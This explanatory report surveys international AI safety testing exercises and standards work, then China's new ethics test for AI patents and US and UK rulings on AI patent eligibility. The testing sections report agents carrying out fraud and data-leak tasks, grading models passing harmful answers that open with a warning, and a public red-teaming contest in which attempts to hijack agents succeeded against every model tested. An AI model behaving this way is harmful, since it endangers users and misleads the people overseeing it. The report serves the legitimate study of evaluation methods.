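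*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise, in which participants translated over 6,000 prompts and had people who knew each language judge the answers. The two models tested gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. A third model also graded every answer, and disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Often the grading model accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful information.

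The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, found that differences in national copyright law cause a scoring problem that better software cannot fix. One of the prompts testing whether a model would help to infringe copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, fifty years after his death, but British copyright lasts twenty years longer. Refusing the request is therefore correct in Britain but unnecessary in Canada, so the two countries can't share a score on that question even if they agree on everything else.

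The agent exercise covered AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and data leak tasks and the other in about 23%. Human and AI graders disagreed more often than in the language exercise, on 15% to 41% of tasks depending on the language and the grading model. In some cases an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which human graders counted as a failure but some AI graders passed. The Canadian team warned against trusting good scores in Farsi, because agents often failed to complete harmful tasks when they could not operate the translated tools. The team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

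The AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, ran the hacking tests with two other members, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Each model had ten attempts at 119 tasks from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. The members then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output made one model worse and did not affect the other.

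Faults in the test also affected the results. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar problems, such as missing files or no internet connection, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's.

The United States did not join the language and agent exercises, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench. It has continued to work with Britain on a smaller scale. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted a public red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and CAISI, the British institute and several AI developers helped analyze the data. According to NIST, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

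### How the counting rule changes a score

Suppose two countries use the same 100 hacking tasks to decide whether a model is dangerous, and both give it ten attempts at each. The model always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves another 30, and has a one in five chance per attempt of solving each of the remaining 40. Only one country has found a better prompt, which raises that chance to two in five.

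| How the country counts | Ordinary prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 38% | 46% |
| Task counts as solved after at least one success in ten | 66% | 70% |
| Task counts as solved only after ten successes in ten | 30% | 30% |

With the ordinary prompt, the average is 30 plus a fifth of 40, or 38. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so counting any success adds almost 36 of the 40 uncertain tasks, for a total of about 66. If both countries treated 50% as the danger line, the country that averages would call the model safe and the country that counts any success would call it dangerous.

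Each rule suits a different purpose. An attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once, so a security agency should count any success. A company that wants an agent to do its accounts needs it to work every time. The choice of rule has just as large an effect in practice. In the agent exercise, one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so its scores under the strictest and loosest rules would differ by 57 percentage points. The other model's would differ by 49 points.

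Even when everyone counts the same way, a score can still be ambiguous. NIST has distinguished a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its likely score on all similar questions. Regulators usually need the second figure, which is much less certain when the set has only 79 tasks. A foreign government that receives only a percentage cannot tell which figure it has, how many attempts the model had, or who wrote the prompt.

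### The network's guide and the Paris pledge

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first common guide, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The guide covers automated evaluations. Its main rule, which follows from the lessons of the exercises, is that evaluators comparing models should always grade answers with the same criteria and the same graders. They may vary the prompts to find out the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. If they do, they should record each change and its effect.

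The guide leaves out agent tests, red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. These evaluations are the most relevant to serious misuse and loss of control, so for now the common method covers the easiest part of the work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority.

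The guide draws heavily on American work, although the United States was absent from the 2025 exercises. It explicitly builds on NIST's draft on automated benchmarks and takes its three design principles from that draft. The US government wanted American methods to spread abroad, and this document has helped spread them. The "American values" are less evident, because the text is about graders, prompts and error checking.

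In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a more specific promise in Paris on November 9. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository for them (Government.nl, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). They also recognized the network's role in making results comparable.

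The signatories promised to publish results in the same form, but not to accept one another's results. Only four of the network's ten members signed (Britain, Canada, France and Japan), and neither the United States nor China did. The declaration refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a government could still adopt another country's method.

### The ISO route

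The formal route to shared tests is SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, where China has a seat. Part 2 of its AI testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, explains how to apply established software testing standards to AI systems. It does not settle how to test a chatbot, which can answer the same request differently each time and has no single correct output for most requests.

Singapore has proposed filling that gap with ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard method for testing generative AI by benchmarking and red-teaming. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release of April 20, describes the proposal, which SC 42 discussed that week at a plenary meeting hosted by Singapore. Singapore had led the language exercise and half of the agent exercise, so it can bring the institutes' experience into a committee that includes countries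 outside the network.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, a law firm's note, gives the project's designation as "ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8". AWI stands for approved work item, which means the project has no committee draft yet. TS stands for technical specification, the same provisional kind of document that China chose for its guideline. That guideline took 15 months to go from approved project to committee draft. At the same pace, Singapore's text would reach committee draft around the middle of 2027 and be published later.

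NIST is preparing its own contribution, a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST writes zero drafts with public comments, then offers them to a standards body as a starting point. Akin's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates the draft's outline to July 29, 2025, with comments due by September 12. In May 2026 a task group of NIST's consortium was still working on the text. NIST expects a standards body to change its zero drafts, since they are only proposals once they leave the agency.

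NIST's *Outline* deals with a fast-moving subject by covering the general process of testing in the main text and particular methods in an appendix, because the methods are so diverse and some are immature. NIST also asked reviewers how its approach would fit with existing ISO and IEC guidance on AI testing. NIST will need a good answer, because Singapore's project is already under way in SC 42 and the committee is unlikely to want two competing documents.

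### Speed, openness and legal weight

The institutes' pilot test took about two months, but agreeing on common rules took them much longer. Their first guide appeared 20 months after the network's launch and covers only automated tests. ISO will probably need at least as long for Part 8. The network's speed advantage is therefore smaller for written methods than for joint experiments, where ISO does not compete.

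ISO and the network are open in different ways. ISO admits any country's standards body, and its members can vote against a text, but its working drafts are not public and it sells the finished documents. The network has ten members and no obvious way for others to join, but anyone can read its reports and guide for free, and Singapore put the prompts from the language exercise online. That lets outsiders check the method in some detail.

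Neither route binds anyone directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. The network's guide may still gain some indirect force in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and an evaluator could cite the guide as evidence of good method.

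An ISO text is in a stronger position because the WTO rule favors international standards. A technical specification has less authority than a full standard, and governments could dispute whether the rule covers it. Even so, a ministry in Jakarta or Brasília that needs a testing requirement will find it easier to cite an ISO document than a guide from a group it does not belong to.

### Fixed tests and changing models

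Developers release new models every few months, but an ISO project takes years. Critics of standardization can also point to the institutes' own exercises. The institutes knew that two of the pilot's three tests were probably already too easy to separate good models from better ones. Seah and colleagues caution that a token limit that was ample for their models may be too low for more capable ones, so a standard that prescribed it could make later models look less dangerous than they are. A published test also loses its value once it gets into training data. The network's guide adds that automated grading can push evaluators toward testing whatever software can score. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) finds that the newest models are exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

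But most of the problems in the exercises had little to do with the age of the models. Software misread an answer, a task named a file that did not exist, and graders disagreed about whether a half-finished crime counts as a failure. Rules on such points would have helped in 2024 and will still help when these models are obsolete. Developers want common practices too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, welcomed NIST's project in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and called rigorous testing essential for trust. Its member companies have an interest in a single testing method, but so do small governments that cannot afford to develop their own.

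The supporters' case for a standard holds for the testing procedure, but the critics are right about the test questions. A durable standard would specify how evaluators check tasks, count attempts, grade answers and report uncertainty, and keep the tasks in lists that institutes can replace every few months. NIST's outline already tends toward this approach.

A common procedure would still not settle the hardest cases, because a country needs to see how another tested before it can recognize the results. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for disclosing as much as possible, except for sensitive material such as data on biological weapons or hacking. Governments most want each other's results on those subjects. An outside government can check a Singaporean fraud test line by line, but it has to trust the NSA's classified test of hacking ability.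 Recognition will probably come first for privacy, fraud and language tests, and extend to weapons and cyberattack tests only among close allies.

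## China's patent office: an ethics test for AI inventions

Since January 1, 2026, Chinese patent examiners have had to refuse a patent on an AI invention if the way it collects data or makes decisions breaks the law, offends social morality or harms the public interest. The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the government's patent office, introduced this ethics test in Order No. 84, a revision of its Patent Examination Guidelines. Examiners judge the AI system from a written description alone, without running the model as AI institutes do.

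### What a refusal takes away

A patent only lets its owner stop competitors from using an invention, so the owner of a patented medical AI system still needs a regulator's approval to sell it. A company whose application fails can still sell its system if no other law forbids it. CNIPA normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, often before it decides, so even a refused application can leave a full description of a dubious method online for competitors to copy.

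Going without a patent still puts the company at some disadvantage because investors value patents. Chinese companies also need their own intellectual property to qualify as high-tech enterprises, which pay 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%. But a firm that sells face recognition can keep its code secret, and most software is obsolete long before a 20-year patent would expire.

### Four steps that examiners check

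Article 5 of China's Patent Law has long barred patents on inventions that violate the law or social morality or harm the public interest. Xu's *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications* (2026) reports that examiners used it mainly against products that were criminal in themselves, such as gambling machines and equipment for counterfeiting money, and against techniques such as human cloning. CNIPA's *《专利审查指南》（2023）修改解读（三）* (2024) explains that, in the previous revision of its examination guidelines, the office named the law behind each example of an illegal invention. It dropped one example, equipment for forging antiquities, because no law expressly forbids copying them.

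The new clause applies Article 5 to the steps within an algorithm. CNIPA's order, *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025), lists data collection, label management, rule-setting, and recommendation or decision-making. Suppose a company invents insurance software that collects customers' phone records, labels some customers as risky, sets a price rule for each label and quotes each person a price. An examiner can object to any of these steps, even if the mathematics is new.

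Examiners can also read the description where necessary, not just the claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent would cover, so a company can't avoid the test by leaving the ethically problematic part out of its claims. Two attorneys at a Beijing patent firm, 崔 and 党 (2026), point out in *中国『専利審査指南』の改正要点の解説* that CNIPA applies the revision to applications already pending on January 1. That is hard on earlier applicants, because patent law does not let them add new information to a description after filing.

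### A mattress shop and a driverless car

CNIPA added two examples of applications that examiners should refuse. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) translates both in full.

In Example 1, a display stand in a shopping mall photographs customers who look at mattresses. Software identifies each person by face, and a server works out which mattresses they really like so that the shop can target its marketing. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras that identify people in public places only where public safety requires them, and only with prominent signs. Using the images for any other purpose requires each person's separate consent. CNIPA concludes that the invention violates the law because selling mattresses has nothing to do with public safety, the customers clearly do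 not notice the collection, and the application never showed that the collection was lawful.

Example 2 is a method for training a driverless car to choose a path when it cannot avoid a collision. The training data include the car's speed, the distance and movement of obstacles in its own lane and the next one, and the sex and age of pedestrians. The model learns from the paths that vehicles took in past emergencies. CNIPA refuses the patent on grounds of social morality, because human lives have equal value regardless of age or sex. It adds that such a car would reinforce prejudice and make the public afraid of the roads.

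The second refusal depends on the applicant's stated purpose, which is for the model to determine whom the car protects and whom it hits. A developer could use age for a better reason, for example because small children are more likely to run into the road, and the Guidelines do not settle that case. Deleting age and sex from the inputs would not guarantee equal treatment either, because a model that learns from camera images can pick up both from a pedestrian's appearance. An examiner who only reads the application would not detect this.

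CNIPA gave no AI example for the third ground, harm to the public interest, and lawyers have started to guess how far the test extends. Xu expects examiners to refuse an AI system that recommends weaker treatment to patients who seem unable to pay. 崔 and 党 point to China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which bar shopping apps from charging loyal customers more than new ones. The same rules require such services to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". If examiners treat those rules as part of the law under Article 5, they could use the clause that protects shoppers' facial data to refuse a news recommendation algorithm for political reasons. CNIPA has not said that they should, but the wording does not prevent it.

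### Known models and unexplained models

Two other changes affect many more applications than the ethics clause will. The first concerns inventive step, the requirement that an invention not be obvious to a specialist. In Example 18, an applicant trains a model to count ships in photographs. An earlier document described the same steps for counting fruit on trees: collect pictures, mark the position of each object, split the data into training and test sets, and train the model. Ships look different from fruit, but the applicant did not change the model or the training to account for this, so the method is not inventive.

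Example 19, a model that grades tangled heaps of scrap steel by average size from photographs, succeeds. An earlier system could recognize types of scrap. The applicant rearranged the neural network's layers to pick out color, edges and texture in the overlapping pieces, which made the grading more accurate. Marks & Clerk (2025), a firm of patent attorneys, finds CNIPA's approach broadly similar to the European Patent Office's (EPO) requirement of a technical effect, though CNIPA puts more emphasis on how the algorithm and the technical parts work together.

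In China, moving an AI model to another field can still earn a patent if the move takes real work. Mondaq's *From Faces to Football Fields* illustrates this with a method for aligning several pictures of the same football field. The examiner first rejected it, partly because of an earlier algorithm that checked whether a face in a photograph was too obscured to recognize.

The second change is a duty to explain the model. An applicant who builds or trains one must normally describe its modules, its layers or connections, and the training steps and parameters that a specialist needs to reproduce it. An applicant who uses a model in a particular field must explain how the inputs relate to the outputs. CNIPA does not demand every detail. In Example 20, a face recognition method passes even though the applicant did not say where one component sits in the network, because specialists know it works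 in any position.

The application in Example 21 fails, and its review comes closer to a safety evaluation than either ethics example. The applicant claimed to predict cancer from blood tests and a photograph of the patient's face, but did not identify which of the dozens of measurements in routine blood tests matter. Scientists have not established that a face shows signs of cancer, except in a few diseases such as facial skin cancer. The applicant also had no data showing that the method beat existing tumor markers, or even random guessing. CNIPA holds that such a description does not disclose a working invention. This standard falls far short of a clinical trial, but unlike the ethics clause, it requires evidence that the system works.

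The two duties support each other. An applicant who has to describe the inputs and outputs gives the examiner something to judge under Article 5. The published text can also help outside researchers understand how a product might work, although the company may have changed the model since filing.

### Where the test came from

CNIPA presents the revision as carrying out orders from China's leadership. Its official explanation, *「専利審査指南」の改正に関する説明* (2025), starts with President Xi Jinping's instructions on intellectual property and the decisions of recent Communist Party meetings. 崔 and 党 cite a more specific source, Xi's April 2025 call for faster work on AI laws and ethical rules to make the technology safe, reliable and controllable.

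The dates suggest a looser connection. CNIPA opened its draft for public comment on April 30, 2025, so officials had probably written most of it before Xi spoke. The "AI Plus" plan came later, in August. CNIPA had already issued trial guidance on AI patents in December 2024, and its *关于《人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）》的说明* (2024) attributes the guidance to instructions from the Party leadership and the State Council to improve patent policy for AI and other new fields. The leadership seems to have set the direction and left the content to the patent office.

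The stated aim appears in the examiners' rules almost word for word. At a press conference in November 2025, the CNIPA official Jiang Tong said the stricter review would keep AI in line with laws, social morality and public interests, which are the three grounds of Article 5. CNIPA created the section on AI and big data by renaming an existing section on algorithms and adding the ethics clause, though Jiang called it the first of its kind, according to CGTN's *China to tighten ethical review of AI patents* (2025). Xi's demand for controllable AI is less evident in the rules. Neither refused example involves an AI that escapes its operator, attacks computers or helps someone make a weapon, although an examiner could probably refuse a patent on such a system for harming the public interest.

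### How far an examiner can enforce a norm

An applicant can meet much of the test by including the right statements in the application. Xu advises companies to describe how the software asks users for consent, to state that they own their databases or have permission to use them, and to avoid labels based on age, sex or religion. The American law firm Kilpatrick recommends a statement on privacy and fairness in every AI-related application (Kilpatrick's *China's Revised Patent Examination Guidelines for AI*). Such a statement does not bind the company when it builds the product. Examiners do not check on site whether the software asks for consent, and CNIPA does not inspect products after it grants a patent.

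Careful wording can also hide a bad idea. Xu thinks software that labels people as suspects because of their skin color or clothing would fail the test, but software that does so by analyzing their facial muscle movements would pass. Many psychologists doubt that facial movements reliably reveal emotion, let alone guilt, so the second system could harm innocent people just as badly.

The test still has some force. Companies face it early, often before a product exists, and it makes their lawyers ask where the data came from. It can also matter after a patent is granted, because anyone may ask CNIPA to invalidate a Chinese patent under Article 5. A company sued for infringement has a strong incentive to search its opponent's patent for unlawful data collection, and may do so more thoroughly than the examiner did.

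No 2026 refusal under the new clause seems to have become public, but that is weak evidence of leniency because examination takes 15.5 months on average. CNIPA would decide a typical application from January 2026 in about April 2027. Examiners may already have raised the objection against older applications, but an applicant who receives one can quietly withdraw. The AI-related decision that did attract attention concerned evidence. According to a summary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, CNIPA ruled in a case about a tungsten-zirconium alloy that ChatGPT's answers do not reliably show what specialists knew before the filing date.

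*人工智能时代科技伦理的专利法回应* (刘, 2025), a Chinese law journal article from before the revision, argues that the ethical rules in patent law are failing and becoming hollow. It notes that business methods and gene sequences became patentable one after another despite ethical objections. CNIPA's examples answer part of that criticism, since an examiner can now cite a concrete case, but they do not make the patent office a safety regulator. Germany regulates more directly through its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which forbids a car's accident-avoidance system from weighing lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer that ignores the rule cannot get a permit to operate the car. China's privacy law is also more direct than patent examination, because it allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover for serious violations.

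### Europe, the United States and trade law

European patent law also has a moral exclusion. Under Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, the EPO must refuse a patent if commercial use of the invention would be contrary to "ordre public" (roughly, public order) or morality. A legal ban on that use is not sufficient grounds for refusal. The EPO reserves the exclusion for extreme cases, such as anti-personnel mines, and its examiners ask whether the public would find the invention so abhorrent that a patent would be inconceivable. Most disputes have been about biology. The EPO allowed a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer after weighing the animal's suffering against the medical benefit. In 2008 it ruled out patents on human stem cells that researchers could obtain only by destroying embryos.

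The United States has no general exclusion of this kind. In 1817 Justice Joseph Story wrote that a "useful" invention could not be an immoral one, such as a new way to poison people. Courts later used this idea to reject patents on gambling machines, but the federal appeals court for patents largely abandoned it in *Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* (1999). That case was about a drinks dispenser with a decorative bowl that customers took for the source of their drink. The judges ruled that the deception did not make the invention useless, and left consumer protection to other agencies. Congress has made a few specific exceptions, for inventions useful only in atomic weapons and for human organisms. The more important limit on AI patents is the rule against patenting abstract ideas, which is not based on ethics.

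The table applies these rules to CNIPA's two examples. The European and American entries are predictions because neither office has published a decision on such a case.

| Office | Face recognition in a mattress shop | Car that ranks pedestrians by age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| CNIPA | Refusal: violates privacy law | Refusal: offends social morality |
| EPO | Probably no moral objection, since illegality alone is not enough | Arguable, but the threshold is very high |
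| US Patent and Trademark Office | No moral objection | No moral objection |

Article 27.2 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, sets the international limit. A country may exclude an invention from patents if preventing its commercial use is necessary to protect public order or morality, including human life and health. It may not do so merely because its own law prohibits that use. Under a matching rule in China's implementing regulations, an invention does not violate the law for the purposes of Article 5 if the law forbids only its use.

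CNIPA's refusal of the driverless car fits Article 27.2 easily, because it rests on the equal value of human lives. The refusal of the mattress system is harder to defend. Chinese law would allow the same cameras if every shopper consented, so China can hardly claim that it must prevent the invention's commercial use. CNIPA's best answer is that the applicant described covert collection, which makes the invention itself unlawful, and that privacy is part of public order. No WTO panel seems to have interpreted the article, and this question is unlikely to produce the first case, because a company that can solve the problem with a paragraph about consent has little reason to ask its government to sue.

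### Why other offices have not copied it

TRIPS permits moral exclusions but does not require them, so no country has to follow China. Many countries already have a general moral exclusion. Japan, for example, bars patents on inventions that threaten public order, morality or public health. These general clauses lack CNIPA's list of algorithmic steps and its worked examples.

The EPO has particular reasons for restraint. The EU already bans some harmful AI directly, such as most emotion recognition at work. But the EPO also grants patents for countries outside the EU, where such a system may be legal, and under Article 53(a) it cannot treat a ban as proof of immorality. Its summary of the Chinese revision for European applicants, *China Patent Examination Guidelines 2026*, covers the clearer standards for AI, inventiveness and faster examination but omits the ethics test. An American ethics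 test would need a new law from Congress or a reversal in the courts.

The test does affect patent applications outside China. An inventor who files in one country has 12 months to file in others and keep the original date, but only for what the first application already contains. An American company that may later want a Chinese patent therefore has to explain how it handles consent and fairness in its first filing, which is why Kilpatrick addresses its advice to drafters in the United States. The same paragraphs then appear in the American and European versions, although no examiner there asked for them.

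## US patent office and appeals court: which AI inventions can be patented

US patent examiners must decide whether an AI invention is a technology or only an abstract idea. Unlike examiners in China, they don't apply an ethics test. The patent office and the appeals court disagree about how strict examiners should be. The director of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a presidential appointee, wants examiners to accept more AI inventions, while the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all patent appeals, keeps striking down a common type of AI patent.

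### The bar on abstract ideas

Section 101 of the Patent Act allows a patent on any "new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". The Supreme Court has read three exceptions into those words: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. It reasons that nobody should own the basic tools of science and commerce, such as a formula or the practice of hedging against price changes.

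It is hard to tell whether software can be patented because almost any program can look like a formula. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as a go-between that checks whether both sides of a financial trade can pay. It applied a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the claim is essentially about an abstract idea. If it is, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" in the rest of the claim, meaning something significantly more than the idea plus an instruction to carry it out on a computer. In software cases, the first step usually depends on whether the claim improves how computers work or merely uses a computer as a tool.

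An invention that passes this test must still be new, not obvious and well described.

### Television schedules and a forgetful model

Recentive Analytics sued the broadcaster Fox in 2022 over four patents. Two covered scheduling live events, and two covered network maps, which determine which game each television station shows. In the scheduling claim, software takes in data such as venue availability and ticket prices, trains a model on past events to find what raises attendance or revenue, produces a schedule, and updates it when the data change. A trial judge dismissed the case, and the Federal Circuit agreed in April 2025.

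At the first step, the judges relied largely on Recentive's own statements. Recentive had written in its patents that "any suitable machine learning technique" would do, and its lawyers acknowledged that all machine learning involves repeated training. People had long drawn up such schedules by hand from similar data. The court held that neither greater speed nor a new field of use makes an abstract idea patentable. At the second step, Recentive argued that its inventive concept was using machine learning to generate optimized schedules from live data, but the court considered this the abstract idea itself.

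Recentive's best argument was that machine learning does more than speed up human work, because a model finds patterns no person would notice and improves through training in ways an inventor can't always list as steps. That describes the technology fairly, but inventors receive patents in exchange for teaching the public how something works, and a patent that allows the use of any technique teaches very little. The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it on December 8, 2025, according to its docket, *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025).

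Google's application in *Ex parte Desjardins* concerned a method of training a model. A model that learns one task and then another often loses the first skill, because the new training overwrites its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Google's method estimates how much each parameter matters to the first task and protects the important ones while the model learns the second. If the penalty for a change is the parameter's importance times the square of the change, moving a parameter of importance 10 by 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.4, while the same change to a parameter of importance 0.1 adds 0.004. Training then mostly adjusts the parameters that matter little to the first task.

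The USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which reviews examiners' decisions, had rejected the claims as abstract. On September 26, 2025, eight days after the Senate confirmed John Squires as director, he and two senior colleagues overturned that rejection. They acted on their own initiative and called the Board's reasoning "troubling", according to *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025), a note by the law firm Cooley.

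The USPTO divides the first *Alice* step into two questions: whether the claim contains an abstract idea and, if so, whether the claim as a whole puts that idea to practical use. The table shows the outcome for both inventions.

| Question | Recentive's schedules (Federal Circuit) | Google's training method (USPTO panel) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an abstract idea? | Yes, ordinary machine learning applied to a particular field | Yes, a mathematical calculation |
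| Does the claim improve technology? | No, any existing technique would do | Yes, the model keeps old skills and needs less storage |
| Is there an inventive concept? | No, only the abstract idea itself | The panel did not need to ask |
| Result | Not eligible | Eligible |

The two results are compatible because the Federal Circuit limited its ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing an improvement to the model, and Google had disclosed one. Google still did not get its patent, because the panel left in place a separate rejection of the claims as obvious (National Law Review, *Precedential Shift*, 2025). Squires had argued that requirements like non-obviousness are the proper way to reject weak applications, and that excluding AI inventions at the outset "jeopardizes America's leadership" (Fitch Even, *Desjardins Decision Signals More Positive Outlook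 for AI Innovations*, 2025).

The disagreement concerns the cases in between. One of the USPTO's teaching examples is a method that trains a neural network to detect faces, then retrains it on the pictures it got wrong. The office treats that claim as eligible, but a court that follows *Recentive* might decide that choosing the training pictures is an ordinary part of machine learning.

### What the director can change

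President Trump influenced this rule by appointing Squires, who can steer the office in several ways. He can sit on a review panel himself, as he did in *Desjardins*. He can also make a decision binding on examiners and the Board by designating it as precedential, as he did with *Desjardins* on November 4, 2025 (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025).

The office can also rewrite its examiners' manual. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), a December 5 memo from Deputy Commissioner Charles Kim, added *Desjardins* to the manual with immediate effect. Examiners must first check whether the application describes an improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognize it, and then whether the claim includes the steps that produce the improvement. A bare assertion of an improvement is not enough. Examiners may not dismiss parts of a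 claim as "generic computer components" without considering whether those parts solve a technical problem. The USPTO has also issued guidance on sworn declarations about eligibility, which applicants can use to submit evidence of an improvement.

Squires sped up a change that was already under way. Kim sent a similar reminder on August 4, 2025, more than a month before Squires took office, to the examiners who handle most software applications (Morgan Lewis, *USPTO Issues Memorandum Reminding Examiners Regarding Subject Matter Eligibility Evaluation*, 2025).

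The USPTO's guidance on patent eligibility does not bind courts, because Congress lets the office set its own procedures but not decide what the Patent Act means. In 2020, an inventor named Rudy complained that the Board had treated the guidance as law. The Federal Circuit agreed that the guidance "does not carry the force of law" (ruling on FindLaw), but it still rejected his application under its own cases. The court repeated the point in a later case about a loyalty points program (White & Case, *Federal Circuit reaffirms the lack of authority in the USPTO's §101 Guidance*) and again declined to adopt the guidance in a 2025 opinion (Patently-O, *Thanks for Your Input*, 2025).

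The court also reviews only some of the office's decisions, because an applicant can appeal a refusal but nobody appeals when the office accepts a claim. The generous reading in *Desjardins* will therefore reach the judges mainly through lawsuits over patents granted since. The director's aim has thus reached examiners unchanged, but its effect on what patent owners can enforce will take years to show.

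### The rulings and bills of 2026

On July 7, 2026, the Federal Circuit decided its clearest test so far of whether *Desjardins* had changed anything outside the patent office. Dental Monitoring had sued Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign braces, over patents on using a "deep learning device" to assess patients' photographs of their teeth. According to Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*, the judges applied *Recentive* and found the claims abstract. The patents required training on more than 1,000 labeled dental images, which the court treated as normal practice. They also named well-known networks from Google and Microsoft as suitable, which made it hard to argue that the model was new. The ruling is nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it.

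Other software rulings that year mostly went against the patent owners, though in July the court revived some claims in a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames (Esfandiari, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*, 2026). In September it reversed a trial judge who had accepted claims on calculating profitability (Esfandiari, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*, 2026). The USPTO also still enforces the eligibility bar, at least against computerized business ideas. In October the court upheld its refusal of a computerized method for bartering groceries for silver and gold (Esfandiari, *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Rejection of Pro Se Applicant's Bartering Method*, 2026).

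The Supreme Court denied two more petitions on the subject on November 16, leaving any change to Congress (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026). The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act would replace the judge-made exceptions with a short list in the statute. *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility*, an opinion piece by Osenga (2026), urged senators to support the bill before the Judiciary Committee considered it in July, but there is no sign that Congress has passed it. Recentive might have lost even under the bill, because the list would exclude business processes that people could practically carry out without a machine, and people used to make network maps by hand.

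### Britain lowers one barrier and keeps another

The UK Supreme Court moved in the direction Squires favors, though its ruling left the applicant without a patent. Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a neural network that recommends music or other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. British law, like the European Patent Convention, excludes computer programs "as such". According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the justices ruled unanimously on February 11, 2026 that a neural network is a computer program because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever machine runs it. But they found that the claims still counted as an invention because they also involved hardware.

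The justices thereby dropped a test that British courts had used for about 20 years and adopted the EPO's approach, under which almost any hardware is enough for a claim to count as an invention. The stricter screening comes later, when the examiner sets aside every feature that contributes nothing to the invention's technical character before deciding whether it is obvious. The examiner may set aside a clever way of matching songs by mood, for example, and be left with an ordinary computer.

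In May 2026 a British examiner concluded that the claims lacked an inventive step, according to *Emotional Perception*, an article by the patent attorneys GJE. The office refused the application again on October 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit regarding the patentability of AI*). Recentive's schedules would probably be refused in London too, since its patents added no new machine learning to the business problem. The European method moves the hard question to a different legal test, but it requires examiners to compare the invention with earlier technology before they refuse it. American judges can dismiss a case under Section 101 without making that comparison.

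### Who can be the inventor

The US patent office and the Federal Circuit agree that an inventor must be human. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has filed applications in many countries that name his AI system DABUS as sole inventor of a food container and an emergency light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled against him because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being. They did not decide whether people who invent with an AI system's help can get a patent.

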